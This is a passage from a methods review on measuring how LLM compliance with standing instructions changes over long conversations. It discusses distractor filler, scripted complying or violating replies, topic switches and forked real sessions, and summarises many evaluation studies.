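*A* = exp(*s*₀) / (exp(*s*₀) + exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))

where *s*₀ is the score of the evidence and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores of everything else. Because of the exponentials, a token with a low score takes up almost no attention. Suppose that the evidence contributes 1 to the sum and each neutral token contributes 0.00001. Thirty thousand neutral tokens then add 0.3, and the evidence keeps 77% of the attention. A single near-copy of the evidence that contributes 0.9 would cut the share to 53% without any filler at all. (These numbers are invented.)

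To test this, Liu filled the same space with sentences of the same form as the evidence, giving codes for randomly chosen nouns. Accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Across five models of up to 3 billion parameters, the attention share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much accuracy the models lost, and length explained at most 8%. Liu didn't intervene on attention, so this result is a correlation.

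Almost all the loss of accuracy came from sentences that gave a different code for the same noun. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was at least 0.97 without such a sentence and between 0.25 and 0.52 with one or more. Sentences about other nouns reduced accuracy only a little, which fits the mild effect that Levy and colleagues found with similar paragraphs.

If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and a rival gives it as 7730, even a perfect reader would have to guess which is right. At 32,000 tokens there were about 50 rivals on average, so the very low accuracy reflects an unanswerable question at least as much as a model losing track of the evidence. Since every text of 4,096 tokens or more contained a rival, we can't tell from Liu's data what merely similar sentences do at those lengths.

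### Neutral filler and distractors in larger models

Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, tested newer models by shortening inputs instead of padding them. The task hid simple facts about people and objects in up to 32,000 tokens of book prose. Removing three quarters of the text while keeping every fact made no real difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, but raised Claude Haiku 4.5 from 0.196 to 0.279 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.325 to 0.429. Unrelated prose therefore still lowered the weaker models' scores. When Arjmandi cut text from the middle without checking its contents, GPT-5.5 fell from 0.921 to 0.308 because the cut also removed facts. Shortening a real conversation to make a control arm could remove the constraint in the same way.

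In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of up to 64,000 tokens of filler. Of the five models they tested with neutral prose, three did about equally well in both positions at every length, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 30 points in the middle at the longest length. When the filler was other mathematics problems with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash lost 88 points, although it lost none with neutral prose of the same length. Four newer models mostly handled the worked solutions but lost between 16 and 56 points when the filler was unanswered questions.

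If the filler text contains unanswered questions, a model may answer one of those instead of the target question. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing each wrong answer with the correct answers to the filler problems. In the original five models, 76% of errors in the middle position matched a filler answer, compared with 22% at the end position, where they attribute most matches to coincidence.

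In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) tested systems that fetch passages for a model to read. As a token-matched control, they replaced closely competing passages with weaker ones while keeping the number and length of the passages nearly constant, and the model recovered some of the answers it had missed. *MUDDLE* (2026) made a similar comparison with whole documents. GPT-5-mini scored about the same with random documents as with no distractors, while documents on the same topic lowered its score more, though the difference was small.

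*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) complicates the view, which the evidence so far might suggest, that length matters only for weak models. The study kept inputs at up to 128,000 tokens and varied the proportion of passages that were on the topic of the question but didn't contain the answer. Most of the loss in performance typically came at low proportions, and in one case the first 10% of such passages caused 58% of the total loss. The attention formula predicts this pattern, since each token of an on-topic passage had about 340 times the weight of a token from a repeated neutral sentence.

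They then shortened contaminated inputs from 131,000 tokens to 47,000, removing mostly harmful passages in one arm and random ones in the other. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both. If competition were the whole explanation, removing random passages should have helped much less. So extra length may do little harm in a clean context but lower accuracy in one that contains distractors.

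### Two hundred turns of distraction

Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, ran a test that looks much more like a conversation. They gave a model 12 facts or rules at the start, such as a project's codename or an order never to reveal a secret key. Every later user message contained 400 to 800 words of distracting text, some of which contradicted the facts. At each turn, the model had to summarise the session or answer a question that depended on the 12 items. GPT-4o still had all 12 right at turn 142, when Ma and Liu stopped for lack of time, and a DeepSeek model still did at turn 200.

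This is good evidence that a model can keep a short list of facts intact through a lot of noise, but weak evidence about constraints that are stated once and never repeated. GPT-4o often restated the important facts word for word in its summaries, so the instruction distance, measured from the latest statement, was often only a turn or so, even at turn 142.

Ma and Liu also assumed that the whole conversation fitted in the context window. At an average of 600 words, 200 messages contain 120,000 words, or roughly 160,000 tokens, but Zhang and colleagues give the limit for a DeepSeek model of that period as 128,000 tokens. If the messages were as long as described, the original list may have dropped out of the input, leaving only the model's own restatements of it.

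The contradictions also make scoring harder. When the user proposed changing the project's name, GPT-4o mentioned the original name and asked for clarification. Ma and Liu count this as following the instruction. But users can rename their projects, and a model that accepted the new name would not have forgotten anything.

### From facts to constraints

Most of this evidence concerns finding facts or solving problems, and it may not apply to constraints. A question about the river's code contains the word "river", which helps the model find the right sentence, whereas a request to compare three job offers contains nothing that points to a ban on bullet points. The model also has to follow the ban throughout the reply, often where it would otherwise use bullet points.

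Models may have more trouble following the rule than finding it. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), compliance fell as the accompanying task became more demanding, even though the instruction was prominent and stayed in the same place. The models in Zhu and Yuan's study could usually restate the rule they had just broken.

Attention to a constraint seems to affect whether a model follows it, at least in small models. Xiang instructed a 0.5-billion-parameter model to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. Boosting attention to the instruction raised the share of texts wholly in French from 31% to 94%. This shows that more attention can help, but not that filler lowers compliance by competing for attention.

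McMillan's results are the most direct evidence on compliance, and they don't match the retrieval results very well. As the file of standing rules grew from 25 to 500 lines of ordinary project notes, compliance went from 60.0% to 65.2%, 67.7% and 64.0%. McMillan also added a second file that forbade the comments inside functions that the rule under test required. Compliance was 63.7% without this contradiction and 64.1% with it. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about ten to one for file size and nineteen to one for the contradiction.

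In Liu's task, by contrast, a single rival statement was often enough to ruin accuracy. The difference could be due to the models, since McMillan used Claude and Liu used very small ones, or to the rules, since a specific order to add one comment can reasonably override a general preference for clean code. Neither experiment shows which explanation is right. None of the work described here varies both the length and the type of filler while testing a constraint in a conversation, so Liu's claim that neutral text does little harm has not been tested for compliance.

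Constraints also make it harder to find neutral filler. Random numbers are irrelevant to a river's code, but constraints are often about language, format or tone, and every text has all three. English filler, for example, is not neutral when the constraint is "always answer in French". *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) shows the risk in a test of Korean spelling, where some models did particularly badly when the filler was in English. A first experiment is easier with a constraint unrelated to the filler, such as ending every reply with a particular made-up word.

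### Checking filler before use

An experimenter can catch most of these problems in a pilot run, using probes that won't appear in the main experiment.

1. Read a sample of the filler and search all of it for instructions, questions left unanswered, facts relevant to the probe, and any mention of the constraint's subject. In a conversation, this includes the assistant's replies, which can themselves obey or break the constraint.
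2. Run the compliance checker on the filler itself. If the constraint bans bullet points, count the bullets.
3. Count tokens with the tokenizer of the model under test. Many tokenizers merge runs of spaces, so 30,000 spaces may come to far fewer than 30,000 tokens. Confirm that the longest arm, including the reply, fits in the context window.
4. Run the no-constraint baseline with and without the filler. If the two rates differ much, replace the filler or mix in other text until they are close.
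5. Check that the replies answer the probe. Count those that respond to something in the filler or complain about it, and compare wrong answers with answers found in the filler, as Zhang and colleagues did.
6. Prepare at least two neutral fillers from different sources, such as encyclopedia articles and unrelated conversations, and match their token counts. Report the results for each one separately. If compliance falls with one and not the other, length alone can't be the cause.
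7. Add an arm of the same length with distractor turns that clearly should lower compliance, such as replies that break the constraint. If compliance doesn't fall there either, a flat result with neutral filler may only mean that the constraint is too easy for the test to detect any harm.
8. Fix the choice of filler before running the main experiment. With several candidates and a noisy compliance rate, it is easy to end up keeping the one that happened to produce the expected curve.

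## Deciding what the assistant says in the filler turns

A filler turn contains an assistant reply as well as a user message, and that reply usually either obeys or breaks the constraint. Models tend to continue the pattern in earlier replies, so fifty filler turns can raise or lower compliance even if the experimenter meant them only to add length.

Imitation can make compliance decline over a conversation even if length itself has no effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the constraint bans bullet points and that a model uses them 5% of the time when its previous reply had none and 90% of the time when its previous reply had some. If nothing else affects its use of bullet points, compliance is 95% on the first reply, 81% on the fifth and 73% on the tenth, and it levels off at 67%. An effect of length might produce a curve that looks just the same.

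An experimenter can break this loop by writing the filler replies in advance, but then has to decide whether they obey the constraint.

### Complying, violating and unaltered replies

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, compared the options directly with a test called VerIFY. It has 28 constraints that a program can check. Thirteen concern style, such as starting each response with the word "Indeed". The other 15, which they class as security or alignment, are mostly bans on a word or a letter. They built each conversation as follows:

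1. The first user message states the constraint.
2. The filler turns come from one of two sources. One is a set of factual questions and answers from Google's "I'm feeling curious" feature, and the other is DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations written by people.
3. The assistant's replies in the filler stay unaltered, or a program changes all of them to comply, or changes all of them to violate the constraint.
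4. The last message is one of ten probes for that constraint. Five are ordinary and five make compliance harder. When the word "green" is off limits, an ordinary probe asks about gene therapy and a harder one asks what colour grass is.

The conversations last 10, 25 or 50 turns, counting the probe. Each combination of length, filler source and reply pattern gives 280 scored replies. The table shows compliance rates for conversations with question-and-answer filler, first at 10 turns and then at 50.

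| Model | Violating replies | Unaltered replies | Complying replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 16% → 14% | 39% → 35% | 68% → 63% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 55% → 43% | 70% → 56% | 77% → 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% → 12% | 47% → 38% | 71% → 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | 59% → 16% | 63% → 49% | 83% → 78% |

At 50 turns, Llama 3 70B complied 78% of the time after a history of obedience and 16% of the time after a history of violations. The two histories were nearly the same length, about 4,750 and 4,870 tokens, so length can't explain the gap.

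Even when every earlier reply had complied, all four models scored 5 to 14 points lower at 50 turns than at 10, so imitation doesn't explain everything in the table. Gemma 2 27B lost 12 to 14 points whatever the earlier replies were like. Since the constraint is at the top of the conversation, that loss could come from total length, instruction distance or the number of turns.

The steep fall for Llama 3 70B with violating replies is harder to interpret because the number of violations grows with the length of the conversation. A 10-turn conversation contains 9 violations and a 50-turn conversation contains 49. An experimenter could separate the two effects by keeping the number of violations at nine in the 50-turn conversation and filling the other 40 turns with replies that neither follow nor violate the instruction.

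### Stating the constraint never, once or in every turn

Robinette and colleagues also varied how often the user stated the constraint. In the no-constraint baseline, the user never stated it. In the second arm, the user stated it once at the start, as in the table above. In the third, the user stated it in every message, including the probe. Each cell below gives the compliance rates for these three arms, in that order, at 50 turns with question-and-answer filler.

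| Model | Violating replies | Unaltered replies | Complying replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 15 / 14 / 11% | 36 / 35 / 36% | 57 / 63 / 57% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 30 / 43 / 43% | 35 / 56 / 63% | 45 / 64 / 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9 / 12 / 22% | 34 / 38 / 52% | 58 / 65 / 84% |
| Llama 3 70B | 9 / 16 / 31% | 35 / 49 / 61% | 59 / 78 / 85% |

Llama 3 8B complied 58% of the time when the filler replies followed the constraint but the user never stated it, compared with 22% when the user stated it in every message but the replies ignored it. Robinette and colleagues conclude that for the two smaller models, once the replies comply, it doesn't matter whether anyone mentions the instruction. That's about right for Gemma 7B but too strong for Llama 3 8B, whose compliance rose from 58% to 84% when the user also stated the constraint in every message.

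The every-turn arm also shows that instruction distance isn't the only cause of decay. The constraint is in the same message as the probe, so the distance is practically zero at any length. Llama 3 70B's score still fell from 76% at 10 turns to 31% at 50 when the filler replies violated the constraint, but only from 92% to 85% when they complied with it.

The never arm is also useful for measuring how much the instruction adds to compliance. With complying replies, Llama 3 70B's compliance fell by only 6 points between 10 and 50 turns, but the amount the instruction added fell from 33 points to 18. Over the same stretch, compliance without any instruction rose from 51% to 59%, because the model had more good examples to copy.

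### Unaltered replies are not neutral

It may seem safest to take ordinary text and leave it alone. VerIFY shows why this doesn't work. Hardly any ordinary answer begins with "Indeed", so for most style rules the unaltered replies are violations. Few short answers happen to contain the word "green", so for word bans the unaltered replies mostly comply. These are the results for Llama 3 8B at 50 turns, with the constraint stated once:

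| Constraints | Violating replies | Unaltered replies | Complying replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 5% | 6% | 65% |
| Security and alignment | 17% | 65% | 65% |

The untouched filler had much the same effect as violations when the constraint was a style rule, and much the same effect as obedience when it was a word ban. Whether this model appears to forget instructions in long conversations or to cope fairly well therefore depends on which kind of constraint is tested.

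The results split the same way in the never arm, where the models received no instruction. At 50 turns, complying replies raised compliance with style rules from 2–6% to 25–58%, depending on the model. They did not raise compliance with the bans, which was already about 60%. Violating replies, however, cut compliance with the bans to 15% in both Llama models, apparently because the models copied the use of banned words.

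### The leftover difference in length

VerIFY controls the number of turns but not the number of tokens. At 50 turns, the unaltered question-and-answer filler averages about 4,700 tokens and the dialogue filler about 2,800. All the models except Gemma 7B complied more often when the filler was dialogue, and Robinette and colleagues think the dialogue's shorter length is the likely reason, at least for Gemma 2 27B.

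Their figures allow a rough check, because 25 turns of questions and answers come to about 2,300 tokens, fairly close to the length of 50 turns of dialogue. With unaltered replies, Gemma 2 27B scored 56% after 50 turns of questions and answers and 68% after 50 turns of dialogue. It scored 66% after 25 turns of questions and answers, so most of the gap disappears when the token counts are similar. Llama 3 70B scored 49% after 50 turns of questions and answers, 61% after 50 turns of dialogue and 53% after 25 turns of questions and answers, so most of its gap remains. Dialogue must help that model in some other way, perhaps because its replies are chattier or break the rules less obviously. Matching the token counts in advance would have shown how much of each gap was due to length.

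A bigger limitation is that the Gemma and Llama 3 models date from 2024 and even the longest of these conversations is short by current standards.

### Newer models and a way to vary the error rate

More recent evidence suggests that models still imitate earlier replies, but to very different degrees. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) gave 13 models a user instruction, such as answering in a particular language, followed by scripted assistant turns that showed a competing pattern. Across 16 instructions and up to 50 turns, the average rate of following the instruction ranged from 1% to 99% between models, with little relation to how capable they were by standard measures. Experimenters therefore have to measure how much a given model imitates, because they can't infer it from the model's size or its scores on other tests.

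A single example can sometimes override an instruction. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) describes a test that instructed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to use one word in place of another, such as "letter" for "mouse". One later sentence that used "mouse" in the ordinary way switched the model's preferred completion back to "mouse". Without a conflicting instruction, the sentence had almost no effect. Because the sentence was prompt text rather than an assistant reply, the result suggests that user messages in the filler need the same care as assistant replies.

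*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) has the cleanest design for separating the effects of imitation and length, although its task is arithmetic. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to words. At each turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with scripted ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and scored the model at turn 100. They scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an error in an earlier total didn't make the new answer wrong.

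The arms differ in the share of errors in the history but not in the turn number, so a difference in accuracy between them must come from the errors. If accuracy drops between turn 1 and turn 100 with no errors in the history, the cause must be something else, such as length. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 even after an error-free history. The largest ones, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after an error-free history but got worse as the share of errors rose.

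Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons: training that rewards correct answers may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern, and the model works out each turn afresh because its earlier reasoning is no longer in the input. If this holds for constraints too, VerIFY's results may greatly overstate the problem for current reasoning models. But it may not hold, because a sum has one right answer that the model can check, while a request to compare job offers doesn't prompt it to check for bullets.

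The same method would work for compliance. An experimenter can make 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the filler replies break the constraint, at two or more conversation lengths.

### Earlier verdicts and later ones

Earlier replies can also change later ones when there is no constraint to obey or break. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models judge items one after another in a single conversation, answering yes or no to questions such as "Is this code production-ready?" The items were pieces of code, forum comments and meals. Each of 63 test items appeared either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items with scripted verdicts, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit collected 84,088 responses, but they all concern the same 63 items, so they provide much less evidence than that many independent responses would.

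The average shift in verdicts was the same after 5 earlier turns as after 50. If the same were true of constraints, 5 filler replies would impair instruction following as much as 50. There are no data for one to four turns, so the full shift could occur after the first turn.

The numbers in Temkit mostly contradict its description of the shift as conformity with the earlier verdicts. Every kind of history made the models more lenient on average, and mostly-"no" histories had the largest effect. The paper's bias score is the change, compared with judging the item alone, in how often a model gives the history's most common verdict. For evenly split histories, it is the change in how often the model answers "no". The average score after mostly-"no" histories was −0.113, so the models answered "no" about 11 percentage points less often. They answered "no" 10 points less often after evenly split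 histories, and "yes" 5 points more often after mostly-"yes" histories. In one example, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected a comment beginning "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard" in ten out of ten trials without a history, and accepted it in ten out of ten after a mostly-"no" history.

A likely reason is contrast. The scripted verdicts were correct, so a history full of "no" was also full of terrible code or abusive comments, and a doubtful item looks better after those. AMEL is therefore weak evidence for imitation, but it shows that the content of earlier turns can change later replies substantially. It also shows that an experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of the assistant's replies must keep the user's messages the same.

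Temkit also ran an arm that replaced the 50 evenly split verdicts with 50 factual exchanges that involved no judging, such as a question about the capital of France. On the 21 code items, the shift shrank from 30 points to 5 in GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 in Llama 3.2 3B. Temkit reports these as roughly fourfold and 2.5-fold reductions, but the figures for Nano give a sixfold reduction. Nano's remaining 5 points could be chance. Most of the shift therefore came from the kind of turn rather than the number of turns, although the arms probably also differed in token count, since a question about a capital city is much shorter than a piece of code.

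Another test put five turns biased towards "no" at the start of a 50-turn history, at the end, or spread through it. The verdicts in the other 45 turns were evenly split. The shifts were 36, 39 and 38 points respectively, and Temkit concludes that position is irrelevant. But a history of 50 evenly split verdicts had already shifted the same two models by 30 and 45 points on the same items, an average of about 38. The five biased turns added no noticeable shift in any position, so the test can't show whether their position matters.

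The finding that five turns have as much effect as fifty also replicated only in part. Temkit measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with "Yes". For GPT-4.1 Nano, this was much the same after 5 turns and after 50. For Llama 3.2 3B, it rose between 5 and 50 turns by another 4 points after mostly-"no" histories and another 13 after mostly-"yes" ones. A short history takes less compute, but it isn't a safe substitute for a long one unless the two have been compared on the model being tested.

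### Four kinds of reply

| Filler replies | Question the arm answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted, all complying | Does compliance fall in a long conversation even when every earlier reply obeyed? | Imitation can hide a weaker effect of the instruction |
| Scripted, all violating | Does the model return to the constraint after a run of violations? | A longer conversation also contains more violations |
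| Scripted, constraint cannot apply | Does a long conversation lower compliance when the replies set no example? | Only some constraints allow it |
| The model's own | How often will users see the constraint broken? | Length and earlier violations change together |

For a claim about length, the best filler replies are ones the constraint can't apply to. This requires a conditional constraint, such as "when you mention a price, give it in euros". The conversation can then cover rivers and kings for 50 turns without mentioning a price, and the probe can be a question about what a train ticket costs. No such filler exists for "never use bullet points" or "answer in French", because every reply either obeys or breaks them. For those constraints, the experimenter can run one arm with filler replies that comply and another with replies that violate the constraint at every length, each with its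 own no-constraint baseline, and report both. If compliance falls by a similar amount in both arms, as it did for Gemma 2 27B, imitation of earlier replies is probably not the main cause.

One option is to use a placeholder. Li and colleagues used "Acknowledged" in their sharded conversations, and *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used "[Response provided]" in real chats. But a placeholder may itself follow or break the instruction being tested. For example, a one-word reply obeys a ban on bullets but breaks a rule to end every reply with "mountain". It also gives the model an example of a short reply. When Huang and colleagues replaced earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, the models' new replies became about 25% shorter at the median, which would matter a great deal in a test of a length constraint. Placeholders can also remove something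 the model needs. Li and colleagues found that "Acknowledged" raised scores by 0.22 on tasks that call software functions but lowered them by 0.13 on programming tasks.

Scripted replies should match the style of the model under test, because a change of style would add another difference between arms. A simple way to get them is to ask that model each filler question in a fresh context, once with the constraint and once with an instruction to do the opposite. The experimenter then removes the instructions, runs the compliance checker on the replies and trims them to matching token counts.

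A test shows what will happen in use only if the filler turns contain the model's own replies, because its earlier lapses can lead to later ones. This feedback can depend on details of the set-up. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) ran nine models through 36 turns with either their own earlier replies or the correct ones in the history. The choice of history made no difference with lightly specified prompts, but with one heavily specified prompt, models collapsed within ten turns when they saw their own replies, because each bare acknowledgement made another more likely. The correct history prevented this.

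An experimenter can measure that feedback by repairing the model's own replies. Say that compliance is 95% in a fresh context and 70% after 50 turns of the model's own replies. The experimenter rewrites only the replies that broke the constraint, turning their bullets into paragraphs of the same length, and sends the probe again. If compliance is now 88%, the earlier violations account for 18 points of the fall, and the other 7 remain even with a clean record. (These numbers are invented too.)

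This comparison should use all the conversations, not just those that ended in a violation. A model that failed once will sometimes succeed on a second attempt with nothing changed, and that success would be wrongly attributed to the repair. Li and colleagues guarded against this in 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B by also regenerating the last reply from the unedited history. Replies generated with their placeholder still scored 0.36 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

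Repairing the assistant's earlier replies is riskier when it has acted on something outside the conversation. If a coding agent has saved a file that breaks a rule, an edited reply that shows the correct code no longer matches the file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that such edits do harm. The experimenter has to correct the file as well, or use tasks whose only output is text in the conversation.

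## Separating length from a change of topic

Suppose a developer tells an assistant never to use bullet points, and the probe asks it to compare three job offers. An experimenter lengthens the conversation by inserting 8,000 tokens about volcanoes, so the topic changes abruptly just before the probe. The fresh-context baseline has no change of topic because nothing comes before the probe. If compliance is lower in the longer conversation, either the length or the change of topic could be the cause.

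Filler about job hunting avoids the change of topic but adds material relevant to the probe. The earlier turns may already have compared salaries or shown the model how to lay out a comparison. They may also influence a model more when the topic stays the same. In *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), Llama-3.1 gave conflicting answers to a repeated question more often in conversations that stayed on one topic.

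### A two-by-two design

An experimenter can separate the effect of length from the effect of a topic change by testing short and long conversations, each with and without a change of topic. The constraint goes in the system prompt, and all four arms use the same probe about job offers. Even the short arms need some conversation before the probe, because otherwise there is no earlier topic to change from. The compliance rates below are invented.

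| Filler before the probe | Job hunting (same topic) | Volcanoes (switched topic) | Effect of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (400 tokens) | 94% | 88% | −6 points |
| Long (8,000 tokens) | 86% | 68% | −18 points |
| Effect of length | −8 points | −20 points | |

Lengthening the conversation lowers the score by 8 points when the topic stays the same and by 20 when it changes, an average of 14. Changing the topic lowers the score by 6 points in a short conversation and by 18 in a long one, an average of 12. The interaction is the difference between the two length effects, −20 − (−8) = −12, so changing the topic lowers the score by 12 more points in a long conversation than in a short one. Someone who ran only the short, same-topic arm and the long, changed-topic arm would see a fall of 26 points and might attribute all of it to length. Length alone accounts for 8 of those points, the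 topic change alone for 6, and the interaction for the other 12.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale. With greater length, compliance falls by 8 points on one topic and by 20 after a switch. The difference is much smaller in odds (compliant replies per violation), which fall to 39% of their former value on one topic and to 29% after a switch.

The volcano filler may also differ from the job filler in ways unrelated to the probe, such as containing more lists. Adding a second probe, about volcanoes, controls for most of these differences. Each filler then matches the topic of one probe and not the other, so any effect a filler has on both probes cancels out in the average. Each arm still needs its own no-constraint baseline.

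A constraint can also be tied to a topic. If a user bans bullet points while asking about flats, it may be unclear whether the ban applies to other subjects. Stating the rule in the system prompt, or adding "in every reply, whatever the subject", removes most of that doubt.

A further arm can put a short exchange on the probe's topic between long unrelated filler and the probe, so that the topic doesn't change right before the probe. *BioMem* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in a test of systems that store past conversations and retrieve parts of them to answer questions. The researchers varied how many irrelevant sessions came before the first useful one and kept everything after that point. One system's score rose from 78.3 to 81.7 and then 83.0 as the history grew. These scores show no sign of harm from the added sessions, although a retrieval system may never show the irrelevant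 text to the model. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) reports that irrelevant history hurts performance, yet Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.4% both with a user's full history and with a relevant 5% of it.

### Task switches and the choice of baseline

Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, made an early attempt to measure the harm from switching tasks. They showed four models six turns of one task, all with correct answers, and then made a request from a different task. They compared accuracy on that request with accuracy when there was no history. The table gives the relative change in accuracy when the final request was a multiple-choice question in abstract algebra.

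| Task in the history | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (no switch) | +16% | 0% | −1% | +33% |
| Summarising news | −10% | −8% | −19% | −23% |
| Judging film reviews | +2% | −9% | −13% | +12% |
| Questions about tweets | −14% | −8% | −12% | −8% |

Most switches lowered accuracy, but some of these figures are very uncertain. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 10% after the news summaries, with a margin of error of 11%. When the final request was to judge a film review, nearly all the changes were 3% or less, and several were improvements.

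An empty history differs from a switched one in both length and topic, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. Gupta and colleagues checked whether tasks with longer replies caused larger losses and found no correlation. They also asked language models to rank how different the tasks were, and the rankings predicted the losses only weakly. The four models tested are all old, and neither check included enough task pairs to detect a modest effect.

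*Multimodal Task Interference* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, uses a same-task history as the baseline instead. That makes the histories comparable and isolates the switch much better. But the baseline then contains worked examples of the task, so the measured drop in performance after a switch partly reflects the loss of those examples. For example, film reviews raised Mistral-7B's algebra accuracy by 12% compared with no history, but algebra examples raised it by 33%. Switching from film reviews to algebra therefore looks helpful against a no-history baseline but harmful against a same-task one, so it makes sense to run both.

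### Spliced conversations and announced switches

Joining two unrelated conversations lets an experimenter know exactly where the topic changes. *Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) joined the first two to four user turns of one conversation to the opening turns of another, using one collection of factual questions and one of personal chat. At each user turn, ten models had to answer, label the message as a new topic or a continuation, and list the earlier messages relevant to it. The correct list is empty for the first message after the join.

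Some models detected the switch but still listed earlier messages as relevant. On the factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B listed at least one earlier message at 88% of the splices, while OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, did so at 0.3%. In the personal chats, where one speaker's small talk sounds much like another's, o3 did so at 31%.

A second version of the test opened the new topic with a phrase such as "new topic" or "switching gears", and detection improved for every model. In the personal chats, Llama's detection score rose from 0.55 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Llama still listed old messages at 93% of the splices, down from 95%. With the same phrases, o3's rate fell from 31% to 18%.

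A third version moved the splice from the 2nd user turn to as late as the 20th, and most models' detection scores fell as it moved. Part of this fall may come from the score itself, F1, which penalises both missed switches and false alarms. A later splice leaves more ordinary turns in which a false alarm can happen. If two ordinary turns follow the splice, a model that finds every switch but wrongly flags 5% of ordinary turns would score 0.95 for a splice at turn 2 and 0.67 for one at turn 20. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also found a smaller share of the late switches.

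Sinha, Steck and colleagues didn't measure answer quality, and they count any old message that a model keeps at a topic switch as an error. Success in a compliance test is almost the opposite, because a standing constraint is an old message that the model must keep. A model that is good at dropping stale context might also drop the constraint, and the phrase "new topic" might encourage this. The phrase could instead help by making it clear that only the subject has changed. Detection scores can't be used to predict which will happen, so a compliance experiment should include the switched arms both with and without the phrase.

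### Unrelated turns that did less harm than related ones

*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal et al.) turns single programming requests into three-turn conversations. In the expansion version, the user first asks for a simpler function, then adds features until the request matches the original. In other versions, the user revises the request or asks for tidier code. Programs then test whether the final code works and is secure.

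The control for length kept the last turn and replaced the first two with requests from unrelated coding tasks. With o4-mini, 56.8% of programs were correct and secure after a single request, 58% after two unrelated turns and 38.7% in the expansion version. The other five models showed a similar pattern, though Qwen3-8B lost about 6% after unrelated turns and 12% in the expansion version.

Rawal and colleagues conclude that longer input alone doesn't explain the drop. That's right for the conversations they tested, but those were short. The input with unrelated turns averaged about 566 tokens, compared with 277 in the expansion version. This control belongs in the top-right cell of the two-by-two table, with a short history and a switched topic. It's good evidence that switching between coding tasks does little harm by itself, but it provides almost no evidence about conversations of 8,000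 tokens.

Besides keeping the topic the same, the related turns also changed what the user wanted and left the model's partial code in the history. In the expansion version, the scoring program joined the code from all three turns before testing it, so a mistake in an early piece could perhaps make a correct final piece fail. The experiment had no condition with neutral talk on the same topic. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) comes closer to this, with clarifications that changed neither the task nor the right answer but still lowered performance by 4.43 points.

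A second control put all three turns of the expansion version into one long message to test whether the longer, more complicated wording was the cause.

| Model | Original single request | Three turns in one message | Three separate turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 56.8% | 51.8% | 38.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.5% | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 49.6% | 36.4% |

The long message reproduces 18% to 28% of the loss, depending on the model. The rest appears only when the turns are separate. The model's earlier code is a likely cause, since Huang and colleagues found that removing the assistant's earlier replies partly restored accuracy on mathematics problems spread over several turns.

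In a small trial with 50 tasks, Rawal and colleagues also extended the expansion version to ten turns. The share of o4-mini's programs that were both correct and secure fell from 48% at three turns to 38% at ten. Each added turn changed the request again, so this drop isn't evidence about length either.

### Forking a real session

Real conversations are messier than anything spliced together for a test. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, used 57 real sessions, most of them software projects, in which people worked with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. They wanted to know whether a long session changes how a model talks about itself. In a fresh chat, a model asked for its favourite programming language tends to reply that it has no preferences. After hours of debugging, the same model may just say Python. Their method has four steps:

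1. Choose a point in a recorded session and copy everything before it.
2. Add a probe to the copy, record the reply and throw the copy away. The session itself never contains the probe, so one probe can't affect the next.
3. Do the same with meaningless "lorem ipsum" filler that has as many characters as the session and the same turn structure.
4. Have a language model score each reply from 0 to 3, where 3 means a typical assistant's answer. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

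They tried one session on 23 models, with up to 12 forking points. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 had essentially none. On plain factual questions, such as the capital of France, the gap was zero for 21 of 22 models.

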